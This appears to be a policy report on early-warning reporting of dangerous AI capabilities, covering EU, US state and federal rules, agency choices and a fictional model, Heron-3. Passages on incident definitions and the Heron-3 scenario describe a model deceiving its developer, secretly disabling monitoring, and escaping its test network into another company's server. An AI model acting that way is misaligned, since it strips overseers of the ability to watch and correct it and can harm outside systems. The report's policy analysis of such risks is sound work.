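The entries on evidence, mitigations and computation follow O'Brien and colleagues. Those on tendencies, access and rivals are additions to their list, which the coordinator needs to estimate the lead time and judge the risk of an accident. The forecast is also an addition, although O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a reporting law should consider the expected capabilities of planned models.

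Officials can learn from the report what kind of software is at risk, but an attacker would find no method in it to copy. A thief could still use it to see which company to target. The request gives the coordinator a decision to make by a set date. Without it, an official might file the report as background information.

### What a form can miss

A written form records what the developer has tested and chosen to disclose. Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI Emergency Preparedness* that the rules then in force under President Biden's executive order did not require a company to tell the government about a dangerous ability if staff noticed it during development but not through a formal safety test.

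They propose that an agency regularly interview researchers at the top three to five developers, perhaps every month. Officials would ask about the most impressive capabilities staff had seen, how much AI was speeding up the company's own research, which abilities seemed most worrying for national security, and how the company approached safety. Inspectors in nuclear security and aviation already hold similar interviews. One round a month at each company would total only 36 to 60 rounds a year.

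Interviews could reveal a researcher's concern weeks before a test confirmed it. They could also show that staff disagreed with the official account. But a few conversations are weak evidence about what a model can do, and employees may be reluctant to contradict their employer. Interviewers would need to know enough about AI to recognise an important answer. Wasil and colleagues also propose placing auditors permanently inside companies, which would give the government much better access but cost more. Interviews are better as a supplement to written reports than as a replacement, because another agency can check a test result more easily than an impression.

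### Who should receive the reports?

O'Brien and colleagues estimate that a coordinator would need about $8 million a year to handle 100 to 1,000 reports. That includes $6 million for 15 staff at $400,000 each, $1.5 million for technology, $300,000 for outreach and $200,000 for training. They based the estimate on CISA's budget for managing software vulnerabilities.

The number of reports would determine how much time staff could spend on each one. If all 15 people spent 230 days a year on reports, they would have about 35 working days for each of 100 reports, but only three and a half for each of 1,000. O'Brien and colleagues expected most early reports to come from 5 to 10 companies that ran tests roughly every quarter. If each company reported separately on the six dangers in the earlier table, that would make 120 to 240 reports a year. Monthly tests, which now look more appropriate because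 hacking ability has been improving so quickly, would make 360 to 720. The $8 million covers only the coordinator, so agencies would need more money to repeat evaluations and respond to the results.

The full paper does not choose where in government to place the coordinator. *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security*, a shorter memo by three of the same researchers (Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee, 2024), recommends the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that administers export controls. There are several other candidates.

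| Candidate | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Safety institute (CAISI in the US, AISI in the UK) | Can test models itself, and companies may speak more freely to a body that does not regulate them | Has little power to demand reports or order a response |
| Security agency (CISA) | Already passes threat information between agencies and companies | Less experience of testing AI models |
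| Commerce regulator (BIS) | Knows the chip industry and has handled reports on AI models | Shared little of that information with other agencies |
| Energy Department | Has classified laboratories and nuclear experts | The office proposed for the job was small |
| Industry body (the Frontier Model Forum) | Could start without a new law and hire staff more easily | Non-members may not take part, and members would be overseeing themselves |

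Kolt and colleagues offer four criteria for choosing who should receive reports: the ability to protect secrets, technical competence, the authority and resources to respond, and independence. No candidate clearly meets all four. They also suggest that different agencies could receive different information, with biosecurity findings going directly to a biosecurity agency. O'Brien and colleagues prefer a single point of entry, because someone with a finding to report may not know whom to tell, and because a company would then have only one set of requirements to meet.

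The case for BIS has weakened since 2024. Kraprayoon and colleagues chose it largely because it already received reports under an executive order that has since been revoked. A safety institute is now a stronger candidate than it was, because testing a frontier model has come to require rare skills and equipment. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on research into more than 30 frontier systems, including their abilities in hacking, chemistry and biology. An institute that has tested earlier models can tell whether a new result is surprising. The safety institute could receive and check reports, while agencies with legal powers lead the response.

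CISA would be the natural lead on reports about hacking, and it has useful links abroad. With the NSA and agencies from Japan, the Netherlands and the UK, it published advice to software makers on working with outside researchers, according to HSToday's *CISA Publishes Guidance for Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Programs*.

A defence department could also receive forecasts directly. In its contracts with AI developers, the Pentagon asks for help in understanding the risks of upcoming models "to avoid strategic surprise", according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand in Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, questioned whether companies whose own models had broken into other firms' networks were fit to help build safeguards. The government also has a conflict of interest, because a military or intelligence agency might want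 to use a new hacking ability against foreign targets, which gives it a reason to delay fixing the flaws. The US government already has a procedure for deciding whether to disclose a software flaw or keep it for its own use, and it would need a similar one for AI capabilities.

### If no agency owns the response

A report may reach the right office and still achieve nothing. O'Brien and colleagues call this the "defense gap", and it is widest for dangers that don't fall under an existing department, such as a model that can deceive its overseers or act autonomously. They propose that the coordinator take charge of these dangers until someone finds a better owner. That would be a heavy responsibility for a 15-person office that mainly sorts reports.

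Wasil and colleagues describe how a warning can fail to lead to action. A junior official might receive a report that a model can do AI research and not know whom to tell. A senior official might hear about it but not see why it matters for national security. Even if both understand the danger, the government may have no plan for dealing with it.

*Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) proposes a permanent AI Threat Fusion Center to close some of these gaps. Hersman, a researcher at GovAI, previously directed the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the Pentagon's organisation for countering weapons of mass destruction. She wrote it in July 2026, after a dispute in which the government, with no established procedure for such decisions, made Anthropic withdraw two models for 18 days.

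The centre would exchange secret information with companies. Companies would report what their models could do, along with suspicious patterns of use, but would not hand over identifiable user logs or proprietary information. In return, the government would share intelligence about who is trying to obtain dangerous capabilities and how. Staff with security clearances would combine the two and test models against realistic threats. Combining the information could reveal dangers that neither side could fully see alone. For example, a company might know that its model can help with a difficult step in making a weapon, while an intelligence agency knows that a particular group is stuck on that step.

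Hersman would start with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, because channels for sharing information about hacking are better developed. She would model the legal safeguards on those of the National Counterterrorism Center. Companies would help govern the new centre and have some protection from liability, and officials could not use the information to punish them. She acknowledges that security clearances take a long time and would be limited to US citizens, so only a small group could see the most sensitive material. Others would receive less secret versions.

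The proposal deals well with the risk of a warning getting lost, because someone would have the job of understanding each report and the clearances and contacts to pass it on. The centre would assess threats and send out warnings, but Hersman does not give it the power to make DNA suppliers change their screening or software companies fix flaws. A health or security agency with its own budget and legal authority would still have to do that.

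The ban on punitive use also needs a precise definition. If a report showed that a company was about to release a catastrophically dangerous model, officials would want to stop the release. The company might regard this as punishment for being honest. A sensible rule would prevent officials from using a report to fine a company but allow them to use it to delay a release. Companies would report less freely than under complete protection, but under complete protection the government might learn of a danger and be unable to act on it.

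Hersman recommends exercises to test the arrangements before a crisis, as do Wasil and colleagues. In one exercise, the coordinator could send out a fictional report like the Heron-3 example without warning, then record how long it took for a named official to accept responsibility, a tester to get access to the model and the first defender to begin work. If nobody had accepted responsibility within the ten days the developer asked for, the government would know it had a gap to close.

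## What do the EU, US states and other countries require?

None of the laws described here requires a developer to tell a government promptly that a model has gained a specific dangerous ability, such as breaking into well-defended software. The EU requires the earliest notice, sometimes before training begins, but that notice may contain little more than the amount of compute. California, New York and Illinois require regular summaries of the risks from internal use. All four set separate deadlines for reporting incidents.

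| | Due before harm | Due after an event |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Notice within two weeks that a model meets, or will meet, the threshold; a forecast in the company's safety framework; a detailed report at release | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| California | Published safety framework; summaries of internal-use risks, normally every three months; public report at release | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger |
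| New York, from January 1, 2027 | As in California, plus a statement identifying the company | 72 hours, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger |
| Illinois, from January 1, 2027 | As in New York, but with the framework and yearly audits starting in 2028 | 72 hours, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger |

### How the EU identifies the most capable models

The EU AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". A model belongs to this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities on a par with those of the most advanced models. The Act uses compute as a proxy, presuming that any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations has these capabilities. US state laws set their threshold ten times higher, at 10<sup>26</sup>. According to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a METR guide for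 laboratory staff, every company that has deployed a model above the EU threshold in the EU must meet the Act's safety requirements unless it gets a waiver from the European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

A company can contest the presumption by arguing that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size. The Commission can also add smaller models to the class, using criteria that, according to its questions and answers on the Act, include evaluations of a model's capabilities, its number of users and its access to tools. This lets officials deal with a highly capable model that took little compute to train. According to the European Commission's *Article 52*, the developer's duty to notify applies when a model meets either the compute threshold or the standard of high-impact capabilities. Below the compute threshold, however, the presumption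 does not apply, so the developer has to judge whether its model matches the most advanced ones.

### The two-week notice

Article 52 of the Act, as reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 52 AI Act Procedure*, requires a company to notify the Commission "without delay" and at most two weeks after the model meets the condition "or it becomes known that it will be met". Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, a law firm's copy of the Act's explanatory text, points out that training takes considerable planning and that companies allocate the compute in advance. A company that has reserved enough chips for a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations therefore already knows that it will pass 10<sup>25</sup>, so the two weeks could start before training does.

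Pistillo and Stix, whose precursor scheme appeared earlier, count the two-week deadline among the rules that bring information too late. This criticism is fair when a company discovers a dangerous ability in the middle of training, because it has already sent the compute notice and Article 52 doesn't require another for each new ability. The timing is good for the compute threshold itself, but the notice's content is weak. The notice has to include the information needed to show that the model meets the condition, and a compute estimate could be enough. Officials might then learn that a very large model is coming but nothing about whether it can write exploits.

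Officials learn from the notice which company to question and roughly when, which is useful because the AI Office now has the power to demand answers.

### Does EU law apply before release?

Lawyers and researchers disagree about how far the Act covers models that companies use only internally. The rules for general-purpose models apply to companies that place them on the EU market. As Kodama and Chen quote, the Act's definition of such a model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they reach the market. On a literal reading, a company could argue that a model in internal testing is not yet a general-purpose model.

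Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, find provisions that support the opposite conclusion. The Act covers AI systems that a company puts into service for its "own use", and a general-purpose model falls under the rules once the company builds it into such a system. The main exemption covers only systems developed and used solely for scientific research and development. A model that reviews a company's production code would probably not be exempt, but an equally capable model that only helps to design experiments might be.

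*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), an April report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), calls the EU's coverage of internal use "less clear-cut" than California's but argues that several provisions address it. Article 55 requires companies to assess and reduce systemic risks from the development and use of their models, and the EU's code of practice defines "use" to include use by the developer itself.

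If the narrow reading is right, the EU could receive a compute notice and little else before the model's release. The Article 52 duty would still make sense, because it refers to a condition that a model will meet. But a company that never intended to sell a model in the EU would have a strong argument for not sending a notice.

### The EU Code of Practice

The Act states duties in general terms, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice explains how a company can meet them. Its Safety and Security chapter covers the most capable models. Kodama and Chen list OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the signatories. Meta declined to sign, so it has to show another way that it complies with the Act. The Commission warns in its guidelines that companies in this position may face more requests for information.

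Signatories write a safety framework that divides each systemic risk into tiers. They must also estimate when they reasonably expect to have a model that exceeds the highest tier their existing models have reached. None of the three state laws requires such a forecast. These forecasts could give the AI Office a warning before a model exists, although they can easily be wrong by months.

However, each company defines its own tiers. If a company's highest tier for hacking is vague, its estimate of when a model will exceed that tier is equally vague. Two companies' forecasts may also refer to different abilities, so the AI Office could not compare them directly. An estimate would be more useful if it named a test and a score, as METR's and AISI's forecasts do.

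The second document is the Model Report, which is much more detailed. Delaney and colleagues describe what it has to contain:

- how the company has used the model and expects to use it, including its use in developing, overseeing or testing other models
- a detailed justification of why the systemic risks are acceptable
- all the measures that protect the model from theft and tampering

The Model Report is fairly close to the capability report outlined in the previous section, but it arrives late. According to Kwon and Casper, companies don't have to submit it until they place a model on the market. Before then, the AI Office's main document about an internal model is the company's safety framework, which describes general procedures. Companies must reassess a model when its capabilities change materially, but they decide which changes are material. A company may also qualify for lighter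 reporting if a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed.

Outside testers may learn about a model's dangerous abilities sooner. The Code requires independent evaluators for most new frontier models and recommends giving evaluation teams at least 20 business days of access before release. However, the outside testers usually work for private organisations.

The Code's deadlines for reporting incidents depend on the type of harm. A company has two days to report serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The company then sends updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that.

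### What can the AI Office enforce?

The duties on companies began on August 2, 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until a year later. During that year, the AI Office received information from companies and held what the Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues" with them about how they assess and reduce risks.

Since August 2, 2026, the EU's AI Office has had much stronger powers. It can request documents, obtain access to a model to test it, and order a company to reduce a risk, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The European Commission can fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* adds that officials can restrict a model's access to the market and that refusing a request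 for information is itself punishable. An implementing regulation sets out how the Commission will carry out evaluations and choose independent experts to help.

The AI Office could use its power to request information to fill many of the gaps in the Article 52 notice. After receiving a notice, it could ask for the model's results on hacking tests every month until release. The Commission's guidelines describe requests for information and model access "throughout the entire model lifecycle", which suggests the Commission does not intend to wait for a product launch. A company might still dispute a request about a model it has not placed on the market.

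A shortage of staff may limit this approach, because somebody has to know what to ask and understand the reply. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which the organisation Pour Demain found the office's projected staff and budget inadequate for its enforcement work. Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

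### California's summaries of internal-use risk

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025. Its most demanding duties apply to "large frontier developers", companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year (text of the law in AGORA's database of AI laws, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

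The law covers "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. A large developer must publish and follow a framework that describes how it sets capability thresholds and tests whether a model has reached them.

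The most important duty before release under California's law is to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from ...". The company must do this every three months unless it chooses "another reasonable schedule" and informs the office in writing. The law does not require the office's approval for that schedule.

Each part of that duty leaves a company some freedom:

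- **The trigger is an assessment.** The company summarises the assessments it has made. If it has not assessed a new ability, it may have nothing to summarise, although its own framework may oblige it to carry out an assessment.
- **A summary can leave out the test data.** Kwon and Casper note that officials do not receive the underlying evaluation results and have no independent way to verify the company's account.
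- **A new discovery does not start a deadline.** If tests reveal a dangerous ability the day after a company sends its summary, the company can wait until the next one.

The law exempts the summaries from public records requests and allows only staff with a specific need to know to see them. These limits should make companies more candid, and they reduce the risk that attackers will learn from a leak.

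But SB 53 may also prevent the warning from reaching defenders. It lets the Office of Emergency Services and the state attorney general share incident reports and employees' disclosures with the federal government and other agencies, but it does not mention the internal-use summaries. An official who reads that a model can break into hospital software therefore has no clear permission under SB 53 to tell CISA, though the office might find another legal basis.

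Cal OES's web page on the law, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, directs companies to a single secure portal for both summaries and incident reports. From January 2027, the office will publish a yearly report with anonymised, combined details of incidents. The report will not cover the summaries, so the public will not learn from it what companies have reported about internal models.

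### California's incident deadlines

A company must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident involve harm that has already happened. They are death or injury resulting from stolen model weights, death or injury resulting from loss of control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The fourth, which requires no injury, is a model deceiving its developer to undermine controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

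This fourth kind is the closest SB 53 comes to requiring an urgent warning before harm. It would cover a model that secretly disabled its monitoring during ordinary work, even if nothing else went wrong, but not a model that had shown this ability only when testers asked it to.

The definition also misses some serious events. If an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face injured nobody and caused less than $1 billion in damage, it would count only if the models had deceived their developer. Under the EU Code, the same intrusion could be a serious cybersecurity breach, which developers must report within five days.

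California's legislators seem to have expected too much from incident reports. They wrote in the law's opening findings that timely incident reporting will help the government respond if "advanced capabilities emerge" that may threaten the public. The quarterly summary is better suited to that purpose because it does not depend on an incident, but it is due on a slower timetable and shared less widely.

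### A side effect of the public release report

SB 53 also requires a company to publish a report before or when it deploys a new frontier model. In the report, a large developer has to summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results. It can remove details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

"Deploy" means making the model available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. A company can therefore give a model to outside testers without publishing anything. Giving it to software makers to repair their own products seems to count as deployment, because their main purpose is to use the model. On that reading, a company could not give defenders the model without first announcing it. It could withhold the most sensitive findings, but attackers would know the model existed.

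California could deal with this by temporarily treating access for defensive work like access for evaluation. Without a time limit, a company could avoid publishing a report by describing its ordinary customers as defenders.

### Is a quarterly report often enough?

The value of a quarterly deadline depends on how long companies use models internally before announcing them. Suppose a company reports every 91 days and begins using a model internally at a random point in that cycle. If it announces the model *L* days later, where *L* is less than 91, the chance that a report falls due before the announcement is *L*/91.

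Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview internally for 42 days before announcing it, which gives a chance of about 46% that a quarterly report would have fallen due in that time. Delaney and colleagues note that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before launch, long enough for about two reports. Outside testers had access to GPT-5 for three weeks. If OpenAI had used it internally for only that long, the chance would have been 23%, but OpenAI may well have used it for longer.

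Even a report that is due in time may give little warning. A company that reported at the end of each calendar quarter would have had to describe Mythos Preview by March 31, a week before Anthropic announced it.

Delaney and colleagues propose a faster schedule that would work under the rules in California, New York and the EU. A developer would ask three questions:

1. Is the internal model riskier than anything the company has released? It might be more capable, have fewer safeguards, or come from a new training method that makes dangerous goals harder to rule out.
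2. Does the model undermine the company's existing argument that its internal use is safe? If so, the company should send the regulator an updated argument within 14 days.
3. Have three months passed since the last report? If so, the company should send a routine one, even if little has changed.

With Mythos Preview, a report on the fourteenth day of internal use would have given officials 28 days' notice before the announcement.

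The proposed report covers means, motive and opportunity. Means are the model's abilities, such as hacking or hiding its reasoning. Motive is its tendency to misbehave, and opportunity depends on what systems it can reach and how well the company monitors it. The company would report the same three things about employees who might misuse the model. Details of its protections against insiders would go to the regulator in a confidential annex, because a dishonest employee could use them as a guide.

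This structure would help officials interpret a dangerous ability. A model that can write exploits is less immediately dangerous on a disconnected network than with access to the company's production systems. Delaney and colleagues expect that arguments based on a lack of ability will weaken fastest as models improve. They also want companies to present the strongest counterarguments to their own conclusions and to give reasons for leaving out any evidence. Otherwise, a regulator cannot tell whether a company deliberately omitted a test result or never ran the test.

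The recommended 14-day deadline goes beyond the legal minimum, but it applies only if a company admits that its earlier safety argument no longer holds. A company under competitive pressure may be slow to admit this. A regulator could reduce that problem by listing test results that require a new report, whatever the company thinks of its safety argument.

### Early lessons from California

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a November report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, examines how California should put SB 53 into practice. It describes the law as a way out of an evidence dilemma, in which governments that act too soon may lock in bad rules and those that wait may leave society exposed to serious dangers. Under SB 53, companies choose their own safety practices and disclose evidence about them, and public bodies can then check the companies'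 claims.

A year after the law passed, California still has to set up much of the checking. Singer and colleagues conclude that the state needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models, make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. Officials have not yet decided which companies the rules should cover, how detailed the published frameworks should be, or how to sort incoming information about incidents.

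Stronger evaluation is most needed for reports made before harm occurs. If a company writes that its internal model poses little risk, there may be no outside evidence, and the Office of Emergency Services would need someone able to test the model or at least question the company's methods. Michael Chen, who helped write the Carnegie report, has since joined that office, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who also helped write it, has joined Anthropic.

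SB 53's penalties for misleading officials are small compared with the EU's. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. The EU's maximum fine for a company with an annual turnover of €20 billion would be €600 million.

### What changes in New York on January 1, 2027

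New York's governor signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. A new office within the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the law. Much of the text matches California's SB 53, including the definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident.

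The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* nevertheless improves on California's version for early warning in several ways. As in California, large developers send summaries of their internal-use assessments every three months, but in New York a company needs the office's agreement to use a different schedule. The office may also share the summaries with other government bodies without losing their exemption from public records requests. New York could therefore lawfully share a warning about hacking with CISA.

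Companies must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe it has. The 24-hour rule for imminent danger is the same as California's. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

Large developers must also file a statement that names the company, its main owners and its contacts, and renew it every two years. They share the cost of running the office. Kwon and Casper point out that registering a developer does not reveal which models it is using internally.

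The office's power to make rules may be the most important provision for the future. The office can consider additional reporting requirements if it decides they would improve safety and transparency. New York could use this power to require notice within 14 days of a model reaching a listed capability, possibly without a new law. A company might argue in court that such a rule goes beyond what legislators intended, but the provision's wording is broad.

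### Illinois adds independent audits

Illinois became the third state with a law of this kind when Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315 on July 6, 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the law uses the same compute and revenue thresholds as the other two states' laws and a nearly identical definition of catastrophic risk. The state's emergency management and homeland security agency will administer the law.

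Most of the law takes effect on January 1, 2027. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires summaries of internal-use assessments, quarterly or on another schedule that the agency accepts, and incident reports within 72 hours. Like California's law, it mentions passing incident reports, but not the summaries, to other authorities.

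According to Wilson Sonsini, Illinois is the first US state to require AI companies to hire independent auditors to check their compliance. Large developers will have to do this every year from 2028. The auditor can see unredacted documents and must have no financial interest in the company. The company then publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report.

A yearly audit is too slow to warn anyone about a new ability. It is useful as a deterrent, because an auditor may later notice that a company left a March finding out of its June summary. The audit checks compliance with the law, not the model itself, so a company that never ran the relevant test might still pass.

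SB 53 and the two later laws let a company meet the incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent federal rule, if the state recognises one. In California and New York, that option does not cover the internal-use summaries, which would remain a state matter unless Congress decided otherwise. Under the engrossed text in Illinois, a company that complies with such a federal rule counts as complying with the whole Act, so the rule could replace the summaries too.

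### China and the United Kingdom

The Future of Life Institute compares AI companies' safety practices, and the Chinese duties it lists concern content and arise after a problem appears. Rules from 2023 require companies to remove unlawful AI-generated material, adjust their models where necessary and report the matter to the authorities. Separate rules on synthetic media contain a similar duty. Neither set of rules requires companies to report that a model has gained a dangerous ability.

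Z.ai, the Chinese company that develops the GLM models, told the institute that it had set up a 24-hour communication protocol with government agencies, along with contacts for specific risk areas such as biology and hacking. It could use this channel to give such a warning, but it describes the arrangement as part of its emergency planning, so it may use it only after something has gone wrong.

In the UK, the government learns about capabilities mainly through AISI's own tests. These tests provide stronger evidence than a company's summary would, but they cover only the models that companies choose to share.

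### One invented model under each regime

The fictional Heron-3 from the previous section illustrates how the duties apply together. Suppose its developer, Northmere AI, operates in all three states, has revenue above $500 million, plans to sell the model in the EU and has signed the Code. Northmere reserves its chips on December 1, 2026 and starts training on March 1, 2027. On April 30, the sixty-first day of training, tests show that Heron-3 can find and exploit unknown flaws in common server software. Northmere releases the model on August 2.

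| Date | Who learns something | What they learn |
|---|---|---|
| December 15, 2026 | EU AI Office | Northmere plans to train a model above 10<sup>25</sup> operations |
| January 2027 | New York and Illinois | Northmere's name, owners and contacts |
| January 2027 | EU AI Office | Northmere expects to pass its highest hacking tier in late 2027 |
| April 30 | Northmere only | Heron-3 succeeds against 11 of 40 test systems |
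| June 30 | California, New York and Illinois | A confidential summary of the risks from internal use, if Northmere has assessed them |
| July 5 | Outside evaluators | What Heron-3 can do in their own tests |
| August 2 | EU AI Office | The full Model Report |
| August 2 | The public | A summary of the test results, with sensitive details removed |

The EU learns of the model four and a half months before the discovery, but is told only its size and a forecast whose date turns out to be too late. The first deadline for Northmere to tell any government comes 61 days after the discovery. The states then receive their summaries 33 days before release. Under the 14-day schedule that Delaney and colleagues propose, the states would have had a report by May 14, 80 days before release.

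The June summary might also contain less than the table suggests, because Northmere could maintain that its 35 employees were only testing Heron-3 during training and so it had no "internal use" to assess. If Northmere read "internal use" more broadly and described the hacking results candidly, New York could forward the summary to CISA. California and Illinois would have to look for legal authority beyond their provisions on sharing incident reports. AISI would know about Heron-3 only if Northmere had offered it for testing.

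An accident would change the order of events. Suppose Heron-3 escaped from its test network on May 10 and entered another company's server. If this counted as a serious cybersecurity breach under the Code, Northmere would have to tell the AI Office within five days. The states might hear nothing until June 30, because an intrusion that injures nobody is usually not a critical safety incident under their laws.

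If Northmere instead kept Heron-3 for its own research and never released it, the August documents would never come due. The company could argue that the EU's rules did not apply, and the summaries it sent to the three states would be the only regular notice any of these governments received.

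## What has the US federal government asked developers to report?

No federal rule requires AI developers to tell the US government what their models can do. An executive order required some such reporting for about a year, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The government has relied on voluntary arrangements since. One bill in Congress, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would make developers report a dangerous ability within a week of discovering it, even if nothing had gone wrong.

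### Executive Order 14110

The reporting requirements in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023, are the closest the federal government has come to making capability reports compulsory. They relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. Biden did not need a new law from Congress because the act already allows the government to demand information from companies to assess the country's industrial capacity. Anyone who wilfully refused to answer faced a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both.

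The order applied to companies that were developing a "dual-use foundation model" or showed that they intended to. The order defined these models partly by capability. They were large general-purpose models that were good, or could easily become good, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, such as helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, carrying out powerful cyberattacks or evading human control.

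Nobody can apply such a definition reliably before a model exists, so the order also set interim compute thresholds. Companies had to report any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, or 10<sup>23</sup> if the training data was mainly biological sequences. They also had to report any computing cluster with a theoretical maximum speed above 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second. At that speed, a training run would pass 10<sup>26</sup> operations in just under 12 days. An official who knew where these clusters were would therefore know which companies could soon train a reportable model.

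Companies had to provide three kinds of information:

- their current and planned training, and how they protected it from theft and sabotage
- who owned the model's weights, and how the company protected them
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to get harmful behaviour out of a model

The order required the test results to include any findings about biological weapons, discovering and exploiting software flaws, and a model's ability to copy itself. Companies therefore had to report on capabilities as well as compute, but only on the capabilities they had chosen to test for.

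### The proposed quarterly rule

The Commerce Department first collected this information through a pilot survey in early 2024. In September 2024, its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a permanent schedule. Every quarter, a company would notify BIS of any training run above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, or any very large cluster, that it had under way or planned within the next six months. BIS would then send questions on the order's topics, and the company would have 30 days to answer.

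This timetable would have given good notice of training. The notices were three months apart and each covered the next six months, so a company that planned far enough ahead would first report a run three to six months before starting it. A company that planned later would give less notice.

The rule would have worked less well for an ability discovered during training, as in the fictional case of Heron-3. The proposed deadlines fell on the fifteenth of the month after each quarter. Heron-3's developer, Northmere, would have had to notify BIS of the training run by January 15, 2027, and BIS could have had answers to its first questions before training began in March. Northmere discovered the model's hacking ability on April 30, but its next notice would not have been due until July 15. If BIS had then asked for test results and Northmere had taken its full 30 days to respond, the answer would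 have arrived on August 14, 12 days after the model's release on August 2.

Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day in office. Three days later he told agencies to review everything they had done under it, and the White House said the order had imposed "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" on AI companies. Commerce never finalized the rule.

### Voluntary arrangements since then

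The main voluntary channel predates the second Trump administration. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. The department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. The agreements let the government test the models' capabilities itself, but only once a company hands over a model. A developer that discovers a dangerous ability during training does not have to report it.

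Two measures extended this approach in the summer of 2026. In June, Trump signed an order on agency reviews of new models, called Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security. In August, the administration added a framework for testing models' hacking ability. Both concern what a model can do, so neither depends on an incident. However, companies take part voluntarily, and the August framework does not cover other dangers, such as help with biological weapons.

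The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and AI companies signed on September 29, is also voluntary. In December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. These steps concern how a company manages its models, and hiring an auditor does not oblige the company to report any dangerous ability the auditor may find.

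The task force that set those deadlines also has a process for flagging incidents. That process starts with an incident, so it does not cover an ability that a model has shown only in a test.

### Gaps in general federal law

Other federal laws do little to fill the gap. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, September 2026) found no broad legal requirement for developers to disclose "alarming new capabilities" that had not yet caused concrete harm. A public company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. All 50 states have laws on breaches of personal data. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that misleads customers about safety.

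None of these would normally apply when a company's unreleased model breaks into an operating system in the company's own laboratory. No data has leaked, investors have lost nothing, and the company hasn't made any claims to customers that could be false.

### The AI Incident Reporting Act

Nathaniel Moran, a Republican congressman from Texas, introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act, H.R. 9477, on June 25, 2026, the date given in PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*. Despite the bill's name, three of the triggers in the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) are capabilities:

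- capabilities that "could materially enable or accelerate offensive cyber operations" against important software or infrastructure
- capabilities that could help people to develop, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, "by providing uplift to actors that would not otherwise possess such capabilities"
- evidence that a model, "when unprompted, has demonstrated the ability to materially accelerate or automate" AI research and development

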